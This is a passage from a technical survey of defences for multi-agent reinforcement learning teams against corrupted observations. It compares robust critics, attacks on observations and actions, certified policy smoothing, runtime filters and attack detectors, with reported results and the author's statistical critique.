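A simulator may also have the wrong rewards or the wrong physics. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues model this with an imaginary player called nature, which picks the worst reward function and the worst rule for the next state from a set of plausible ones. They prove that a robust equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of plausible models are closed and bounded. Han and colleagues' games with false observations have no such guarantee. The results differ because nature does not change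 the agents' observations, so the agents know the true state and can choose a separate response in each state.

Their algorithm, Robust-MADDPG, adds a nature network for each agent. The critic's target uses this network's pessimistic reward in place of the reward that the agent received. Although the theory also covers uncertain dynamics, the algorithm and the experiments cover only rewards, to which the researchers added truncated normal noise. These are the average numbers of steps per episode for which a keep-away agent held the target against a MADDPG adversary:

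| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 | 9.61 | 4.19 | 1.47 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

Robust-MADDPG did best whenever the rewards were noisy, although its lead over M3DDPG at the lowest noise level was well within the margin of error. With exact rewards, it held the target for less than a third as long as the other two methods. In cooperative navigation, however, all three did about equally well with exact rewards, so how much this kind of caution reduces performance depends on the task.

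Protection against wrong rewards has no direct use after training, because the agents no longer receive rewards. It might help a team that trains with faulty sensors, because false next observations and false rewards both corrupt the critic's target. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) presents an algorithm for agents that maximise long-run average reward under uncertain dynamics. In its simulations, the robust policy's worst-case performance rose steadily during training, while a non-robust policy did worse against the same adversary. A critic that is robust in this way allows for an environment that responds differently to the agents' actions. A false observation changes the actions themselves, by an amount that depends on the actor, so a fixed set of plausible environments doesn't describe it well.

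### The lowest value that false observations can cause

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, designed a critic specifically for attacks on observations. To show why it is needed, they describe an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward when observations are uncorrupted. A smoothness penalty can keep the agent's mistakes small on either route, but even a small mistake is fatal next to the bomb, so the agent also needs a reason to choose the other route.

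Their method, WocaR-RL, starts with the set of actions that an attacker could induce:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{\,\mu(\tilde{s}) : \|\tilde{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

A second critic, $\underline{Q}$, then learns from the worst action in this set at the next state:

$$\underline{y} = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')$$

Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the exact value of the policy under the strongest possible attack. In practice, they calculate upper and lower limits for each of the actor's outputs and use 50 gradient steps to look for the worst action within them. All the actions an attack can cause lie within these limits, so an exact search would underestimate the policy's worst-case value rather than overestimate it. They train the actor on a weighted combination of the ordinary and worst-case critics.

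In the landmark example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the agent's output anywhere from −0.91 to 0.99, so the target uses the worst push in almost the whole range. A less steep actor would narrow the range the attacker can reach and usually raise the worst-case value. M3DDPG's perturbation, by contrast, has the same length however sensitive the actors are.

WocaR-RL doesn't need a trained adversary or any extra steps in the environment, because the second critic can learn from the replay buffer. In a simulated walking task, it earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than training with a PA-AD adversary did, with about half the training steps and time. The agent learned to lower its body, which makes a fall less likely. In the video game BankHeist, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from 1,308 to 102 and WocaR-RL's from 1,220 to 754. Two methods based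 on smoothness scored about 500 under the same attack.

The method still includes a smoothness penalty, because the worst-case value is low whenever small errors can produce very different actions. The penalty has the most weight in states where the choice of action matters most, which Liang and colleagues measure by the difference between the ordinary critic's highest and lowest action values. In cooperative navigation, that would put more weight on the moments before a possible collision than on the approach across an empty map.

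All these tests used single agents, but MADDPG has most of what a team version would need. Its critics already take everyone's actions as input, so a designer could calculate a range for each agent's action and search all the ranges together. The target would then cover cases such as two misled agents drifting towards each other. However, the calculated limits include combinations of outputs that no single false observation could produce, so the estimate may be too pessimistic. With a budget as large as Han and colleagues' 1.0, an attacker could also induce almost any action at almost any time. Every plan might then look about equally bad, and the critic's gradient would give the actor little guidance.

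### Several critics and physical disturbances

Training against an adversary also makes the critic's estimates less reliable, because the adversary keeps changing. Two recent methods by the same group address this for single agents, but they deal with physical disturbances rather than false observations. During training an adversary pushes on a simulated robot's body, and some tests change properties such as mass and friction, but the robot always observes its true state.

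Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, give the agent five critics instead of the usual two. They start them from different random weights and vary their activation functions so that they don't all make the same errors. The combined estimate is

$$Q_E = \text{mean} + \beta \times \text{standard deviation}$$

where β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. UACER therefore gives extra credit to actions on which the critics disagree, especially early on. This is the opposite of M3DDPG's pessimism, and it worked better than three pessimistic versions in all four tasks. The explanation in the paper is that the adversary already makes good actions look bad, and a pessimistic estimate then discourages the agent from trying them at all.

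After training, Wu and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. UACER scored 342 in a running task and 97 in a hopping task, while the best of the other methods scored 258 and 15. The benefit of adding critics levelled off or reversed beyond about five. The paper gives a proof that the combined estimate approaches the true value, but the proof assumes that the average of the critics is exact if each one is right on average. The average of five independent critics, each with an error of σ, would still have an error of about 0.45σ.

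*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, which keeps two critics and trains the agent on the lower of their estimates. If one critic values an action at 10 and the other at 6, the agent uses 6. When an adversary makes such gaps common, the agent undervalues many good actions, so RACER penalizes the critics for disagreeing. It also weakens the adversary when the robot is close to falling, since an agent learns little from falls it can't prevent.

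Against newly trained adversaries, RACER scored highest in all four tasks, but its leads were smaller than UACER's. In the running task it scored 300, with a standard deviation of 47 across five runs, while the best other method that trains against an adversary scored 258. Robustness varied erratically with the weight of the disagreement penalty. A weight of 0.0001 raised the robustness score in the running task from 214 to 264, but 0.001 lowered it to 205. Some of this variation may be chance, since each setting had only five runs.

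A MADDPG designer could adopt either idea but would need more networks, such as 15 critics for three agents with five critics each. The extra critics might make value estimates more stable when an adversary corrupts observations during training, but neither paper tests this, and Wu and colleagues leave agents with incomplete information to future work.

### What an actor can learn from a critic with true states

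MADDPG uses the critic only during training, so a robust critic helps only through what the actors learn from it. If training uses only true observations, the actors can learn to avoid risky situations, for example by passing each other at a greater distance, but they won't learn to respond less sharply to small observation errors, because MADDPG never updates them on corrupted observations.

A designer can also perturb the actors' observations during training and give the critic the true state, as RMA3C does. The actor then learns which action works best on average across the true situations that produce the same reading. Suppose a reading comes from a situation where the best push is −1 in 70% of cases, and from one where the best push is 1 in the other 30%. If the loss grows with the square of the error, and the same error produces the same loss in both situations, the best compromise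 is −0.4. If the same error produces four times the loss in the rarer situation, the best compromise is about 0.26. The actor learns to guard against the less likely but more harmful mistake, which it can do only if the critic can distinguish the two situations.

No critic can supply information missing from the actor's observations. An actor that received several recent readings might work out its situation, but a critic that receives only the true state may then give it a misleading training signal. Amato points out that such a critic assigns each state one value, however much the agents have found out. The value of a situation can depend on that knowledge, so the critic may not credit an agent for gathering information. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that the resulting error in the actor's gradient can be arbitrarily large, though it had little effect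 in tasks where agents observe almost everything.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) reports that, under stronger assumptions, the error disappears for agents that use only their latest observation. For MADDPG's actors, the cause of the false readings matters. If each reading depends only on the current true state and fresh random noise, the true state and the agents' actions are enough to predict the return. They aren't enough if a sensor drifts, because the sensor's current error affects later readings and isn't part of the true state.

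Keeping the true state from the critic causes a different problem. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analysed a single agent whose critic couldn't observe part of the state. The best policy available to the agent had a control cost only 10.4% above that of ideal control, but the agent learned a far worse one. The effects of the hidden part wrongly appeared as sharp curvature in the critic's value estimates, and the actor followed this error. Giving the agent a memory didn't help. A MADDPG team that trains with faulty sensors could have a similar problem, because its critics receive the same false readings as its actors.

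*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving the critic both the true state and the agents' past observations and actions. This removes the bias but in theory makes the gradient noisier, a trade-off that was usually worthwhile in experiments. MADDPG would need to store the true state alongside the readings that the actors received. A simulator can supply both, but a team that trains on real, faulty sensors has only the readings.

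## Whether the defences hold against other attacks

Researchers have mostly tested defences against the kind of attack the agents faced in training, but a real attacker can use a different kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list observations, actions, rewards, the environment and the policy as possible targets. A team of agents that withstands one kind of disturbance may fail under another, so each defence needs testing against attacks it wasn't built for.

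### An attack on observations and actions together

SAJA, the state-action joint attack, changes both what agents observe and what they do. Guo and colleagues tested it on MADDPG teams, including teams trained with PA-AD, ATLA and M3DDPG. At each step, SAJA picks one, two or three agents at random and attacks them in two phases:

1. **Observation.** Twenty gradient steps change the victims' observations by up to 0.02 per reading.
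2. **Action.** The actors respond to the false observations, and 20 more gradient steps change the resulting actions by up to 0.05 per number.

If $\tilde{s}$ is the false state and $\tilde{a}$ the altered action, the two phases maximize

$$-\alpha\, Q\big(\tilde{s}, \mu(\tilde{s})\big) + \beta\, \|\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\|_2 \qquad \text{and then} \qquad -\alpha\, Q(\tilde{s}, \tilde{a}) + \beta\, \|\tilde{a} - \mu(s)\|_2$$

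The first term lowers the critic's estimate, and the second moves the action away from the one the agent would have taken. The weights are α = 0.01 and β = 0.99. For example, a false observation might reduce a push from 0.30 to 0.22, and the second phase could then reduce it to 0.17.

The attacker therefore needs the actors, the critic and a way to alter commands after the actors issue them. A MADDPG team doesn't use its critic after training, so the attacker would have to steal a copy or train one.

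A weakness of the first phase is that the critic receives the false state instead of the true one. The attack can therefore lower the critic's estimate by making the agents look badly placed, even if the action that follows does no harm. Giving the critic the true state would avoid this.

### What the observation-only results show

The tests used predator-prey, with either three predators and one prey or six predators and two prey. The actors had a memory, unlike those of the 2017 version, and each team used a single critic network. These are the mean rewards per episode for the three-predator teams when all three were victims:

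| Training | No attack | Random observation noise | Observation attack | Action attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MADDPG | 134.59 | 129.09 | 131.78 | 129.74 | 127.26 |
| PA-AD | 140.36 | 137.09 | 135.67 | 133.05 | 130.69 |
| ATLA | 122.34 | 121.06 | 119.83 | 114.99 | 113.83 |
| M3DDPG | 136.30 | 132.10 | 136.52 | 129.45 | 127.37 |

Rewards varied by about 70 points between episodes. Each mean covers 2,500 episodes, so its standard error is about 1.4 points, and a difference between two means has a standard error of about 2.

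The observation attack lowered the ordinary team's score by 2.8 points, PA-AD's by 4.7 and ATLA's by 2.5, and hardly changed M3DDPG's. Only PA-AD's loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. These results don't show whether the defences worked, because the attack barely hurt even the ordinary team. Random noise of the same size hurt that team more than the gradient attack did, whether there were one, two or three victims. The budget of 0.02 is also small, at about 1% of the width of the area where agents usually start.

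### What the joint attack adds

The joint attack lowered the ordinary team's score by 7.3 points and the defended teams' scores by 8.5 to 9.7. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing defences can't stop it, and that better training may make a team more vulnerable by giving the attacker more accurate gradients. The second claim is based on differences of 1 to 2 points between these drops, which are smaller than their standard error of nearly 3. The PA-AD team also scored higher than the ordinary one under every attack, although it had trained for twice as many steps.

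Most of the joint attack's damage came from changing the actions. PA-AD and ATLA train actors to cope with false observations, so they don't directly protect a command that the attacker alters afterwards. The actor can only correct the resulting mistake at the next step.

Guo and colleagues also argue that the two phases reinforce each other, since the joint attack usually did more harm than either phase alone. But the joint attack also had the budgets of both phases. If the phases reinforced each other, the joint loss should exceed the sum of the two separate losses. For the three-predator teams in the table, with one, two or three victims, it did so in only 6 of 12 cases, which is about what one would expect if the two losses simply add up.

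In a separate test, Guo and colleagues divided a fixed total budget between observations and actions when attacking a team trained with FACMAC. This method is related to MADDPG and uses a mixing network to combine the agents' values into one team value. Changing observations and actions by up to 0.03 each did about as much harm as changing observations alone by 0.04, or actions alone by 0.08. Changing observations therefore did more harm per unit than changing actions. Splitting the budget did similar harm with smaller changes to each, which may be harder to notice.

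The six-predator results are of little use for judging MADDPG. Its team scored only 33.67 without an attack, compared with 311.55 for FACMAC, and no attack changed that score by as much as one point. All the defended six-predator teams used FACMAC. With three victims, the joint attack lowered the ordinary FACMAC team's score by 15.0 points, the PA-AD team's by 15.1 and the ATLA team's by 10.1.

### Testing a defence against an attacker made for it

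An adaptive test builds the attack against the finished defence. As in the test suggested for RMA3C, the tester freezes the team's weights and trains a new adversary against them. The tester repeats this at several attack budgets and with different numbers of victims, then judges the defence by its worst result. A gradient attack alone isn't enough, because it can miss harmful perturbations further from the true observation.

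The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defence. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested four attacks on single agents in a simulated running task. With an attack budget of 0.20, an ordinary PPO agent's discounted return of 422 fell by 100 under random noise and by 399 under a PA-AD attack. The return of an agent trained with WocaR, the critic-based defence, fell by 7 under random noise and by 44 under PA-AD.

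Tests of MADDPG defences have included parts of this procedure:

| Defence | Attack on the finished team | Did the attack use that team? |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Observation noise | No |
| RMA3C, RMAAC | Noise, and adversaries from the defence's own training | Partly: the adversaries had learned alongside the agents |
| M3DDPG in its original tests | New opponents trained against the frozen agents | Yes, but the opponents couldn't change observations |
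| PA-AD, ATLA and M3DDPG under SAJA | Gradient attacks through each team's own networks | Yes, at one pair of budgets |

None of these tests involved training a new observation adversary against a fully trained, defended MADDPG team at several attack budgets. SAJA comes closest, since it computes a separate attack for each team and varies the number of victims. But it accounts for only the current step and picks victims at random, although Pham and colleagues found that choosing the victim well can make an attack far more harmful.

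### Why one budget for every sensor can mislead

Most of these tests set the same limit on the change to every reading. Chen and colleagues added a constant error to one reading at a time for a simulated hopping robot, which earned a reward of 3,548 without errors. An error of 0.4 in the angle of its torso made no difference, but the same error in the torso's rate of rotation cut the reward to 415. At 0.2, the most harmful error was in the torso's height, and an error in the rate of rotation hardly mattered. A single limit can therefore be too strict for one reading and too loose for another, and which readings matter most changes with the size of the error.

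Their method gives each reading its own limit, which it recalculates in every state. The tester first chooses a tolerance β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return. The ideal answer would be the largest set of errors whose worst case stays within β. Finding it exactly is impractical, because an attack also changes which states the agent visits. Chen and colleagues instead estimate losses in the states that the unattacked agent visits, and add a penalty for errors that change its action probabilities a lot. This leads to a simple formula for the limit on reading $i$:

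$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here $g_i$ estimates how quickly the value of the agent's actions changes when the reading starts to move, and $M_i$ is a cautious estimate of how much that effect grows for larger errors. The constant κ depends on β and on a sample of ordinary episodes. Suppose κ is 0.4 and $g_i$ is 0.1 for both a position reading and a velocity reading. If $M_i$ is 10 for the position and 2 for the velocity, their limits are 0.03 and 0.15, respectively.

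With a uniform budget of 0.15, the largest loss in the running task was 321 for ordinary PPO and 10 for PPO with a smoothness penalty. With the new limits and a tolerance of 20, the largest losses were 17 and 4. Across three tasks, four kinds of agent and four tolerances, the largest measured loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of cases. Some of the others far exceeded it, including one loss of 128 with a tolerance of 40. Without the penalty on changed action probabilities, losses were usually many times larger than the tolerance.

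The method allows smaller errors wherever the agent is sensitive, so the smaller losses don't mean that the agents became more robust. A faulty sensor or an attacker can cause errors larger than those limits. The method is mainly useful for working out how accurate each sensor has to be, which a designer can then compare with the sensor's known errors.

The tolerance can also hide late failures, because discounting gives them little weight. In the hopping task, the agent with the smoothness penalty lost at most 31 points of discounted return, which was within the tolerance of 40, but its undiscounted reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198 under the PA-AD attack. Discounting would be less of a problem in cooperative navigation, where an episode lasts 25 steps.

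Chen and colleagues tested only single agents with stochastic policies. A MADDPG actor with continuous actions is deterministic, so it would need added noise before the method could be used, as it did for the theorem behind the smoothness penalty. A version for teams would also have to account for how different agents' mistakes combine.

### How smoothing can guarantee an action

Even a strong test can miss the worst perturbation. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for every perturbation up to a calculated size. The agent picks an action for each of many noisy copies of its observation, then takes the most common one.

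The agent between two landmarks can serve as an example if it simply chooses the landmark that looks nearer. Landmark 1 is 0.50 away and landmark 2 is 0.55 away:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the observation and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each distance.
2. Run the policy on every copy. It chooses landmark 1 in about 6,380 of them.
3. Take the most frequent choice, landmark 1, as the action.
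4. Allow for sampling error. With 99% confidence, the true probability $p$ of choosing landmark 1 is at least 0.627.
5. Calculate the certified radius. With two possible actions it is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Here, $R = 0.1 \times 0.324$, or about 0.032.

No perturbation shorter than 0.032 can change the smoothed policy's choice. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies of the observation by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies overlap so much that landmark 1 must still win the vote.

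The radius limits the combined length of the changes. If an attacker changes both distances by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.023 in each, close to the 0.025 that would make the landmarks look equally near. The earlier attack changed each by 0.1, far outside the guarantee. Smoothing can't make a close decision safe. The radius is much larger when one landmark is clearly nearer. With distances of 0.30 and 0.70, for example, the agent could tolerate changes of almost 0.2 in each.

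The guarantee also covers the case an agent needs, where it calculates the radius around a false observation. If the true observation lies within that radius, it would have produced the same action. But the guarantee does not ensure that the action is good.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy can also make it worse. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed agents earned low rewards without attacks and were no more robust under them. The paper's own smoothed agents, which were trained with smoothing, did better both with and without attacks. One of them handles continuous actions, but all are single agents.

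### Why guarantees weaken for teams

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to teams trained with QMIX and VDN. The team's radius is the smallest of its agents' radii, so one uncertain agent can make the team's guarantee very small.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over an episode. Three agents need 75 certificates in a 25-step episode. If each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 53%. Dividing the 1% among all 75 certificates would keep that chance to at most 1%. In the landmark example, this would shrink the radius only from 0.032 to 0.031, because the certificate uses 10,000 samples. Decisions closer to a tie would lose a larger share of their radius, and every agent would have to run its network 10,000 times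 per step.

Mu and colleagues use a less strict correction that limits the expected share of wrong certificates. They also multiply each agent's test result by an estimate of how much its action matters to the team. This makes it easier to certify agents that matter little, but the usual statistical limit on errors isn't guaranteed to hold after the multiplication. Agents that fail the test drop out of the calculation, so a certificate for one step may not cover the whole team.

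Mu and colleagues guarantee a minimum reward for a whole episode by searching a tree of possible futures. Where they can't certify an agent's action, they follow both its most frequent choice and its second most frequent. The guaranteed reward is the lowest one at the end of any branch. Ten such decisions in a row produce 1,024 branches. Their method for discarding branches requires rewards that are never negative, so using it on cooperative navigation would require adding a constant to every reward.

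These are some of their results. The radius is the length of the perturbation allowed in each agent's observation:

| Team and task | Noise σ | Certified radius | Guaranteed reward | Reward under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.1 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.1 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.03 | 0.015 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
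| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | 0.1 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The guarantees are close to what the attack achieved, so they aren't overly pessimistic. But the radii are small. A change of length 0.038, spread evenly over the 18 readings of cooperative navigation, would alter each by only 0.009. The QMIX results also show that a certificate can guarantee poor performance. In Switch, more noise gave VDN a larger radius but a lower guaranteed reward.

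The method counts votes for discrete actions, so it could apply to MADDPG's discrete version but not directly to its continuous one. A continuous actor could instead average its pushes over the noisy copies. If pushes lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the average by at most 0.77. Over a whole episode, this guarantee is weaker than the one for discrete actions. If every discrete action stays the same, the agents follow the same path. Slightly different pushes lead to different positions, and the range of possible positions widens with every step.

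### Filtering observations while the agents run

A designer can also leave the actors unchanged and correct their observations before they act. Zongo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, with about 65 simulated small aircraft per episode. The aircraft shared a PPO policy that adjusted their speeds, and an attacker made them appear further apart than they were.

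The filter gives the policy a worst-case version of the observation. If satellite positions could be wrong by 42 metres in each direction, it shifts the observed positions of both aircraft in a pair that far towards each other, so they appear up to 84 metres closer together. It also makes them appear to approach faster. Across the tested levels of corruption, near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. With accurate observations, however, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so this is a rise from about two near-collisions to eight.

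Zongo and Wei also tried a filter that overrides actions when a formula predicts that the aircraft will lose their safety margin too quickly, but it hardly helped. They argue that the formula predicts only one second ahead, so the filter interrupts manoeuvres that the policy had learned to spread over several steps. However, an action filter can come with a mathematical guarantee of separation, whereas the observation filter depends on how the policy reacts.

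The same idea would be harder to use in cooperative navigation. A closer teammate clearly means a greater risk of collision, but there is no single worst position for a landmark. The aircraft test also used an attacker who always hid danger. An attacker who knew about the filter could exaggerate danger instead and make the aircraft slow down unnecessarily.

Another kind of filter is designed to restore the true observation. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct the true traffic readings from the corrupted readings, recent readings and the last signal. In one test, an attack raised the average travel time under a learned controller to 493 seconds, compared with 428 seconds under fixed signal timings. With the filter, the learned controller's average under attack was 300 seconds. The network takes about 28 milliseconds to run, which is fast enough for a decision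 every second.

Such a filter could detect a jump in a landmark's observed position, which MADDPG's memoryless actors can't do, and correct it. But the adaptive attacks in the traffic tests targeted the controller rather than the filter, and an attacker could instead look for false readings that the filter would accept. Neither the aircraft tests nor the traffic tests used MADDPG.

### Detecting an attack

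The traffic filter relies on a separate detector to decide when observations are suspect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes a common detector that adds up how far prediction errors exceed their normal level over time. Suppose the normal error is 0.10, the detector ignores an extra 0.05, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 1. If the error rises to 0.35, the total grows by 0.20 per step and the alarm comes after five steps, a fifth of a cooperative navigation episode. A single bad reading may pass unnoticed, and an attacker who keeps the error below 0.15 never triggers the alarm.

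Agents can also monitor one another. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network with a memory to predict teammates' actions from only an agent's own observations. A teammate whose actions are very unlikely under the prediction may be compromised. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous actions with a network that predicts a Gaussian distribution over a teammate's actions.

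This could reveal a teammate with false observations, because its actions wouldn't fit the situation the others observe. But the watching agent needs accurate observations itself. If an attacker corrupts the whole team's observations, the watching agent may suspect a healthy teammate or miss a misled one.

Detectors also need to be tested against attacks designed to evade them. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) presents a detector for single agents and acknowledges that an attacker who knows about it can avoid detection by attacking less often. Kazari and colleagues tested their first detector against an attacker trained to do as much harm as possible without being detected. They report that the detector limited the damage even from attacks it missed, because the attacker had to choose actions that looked normal.
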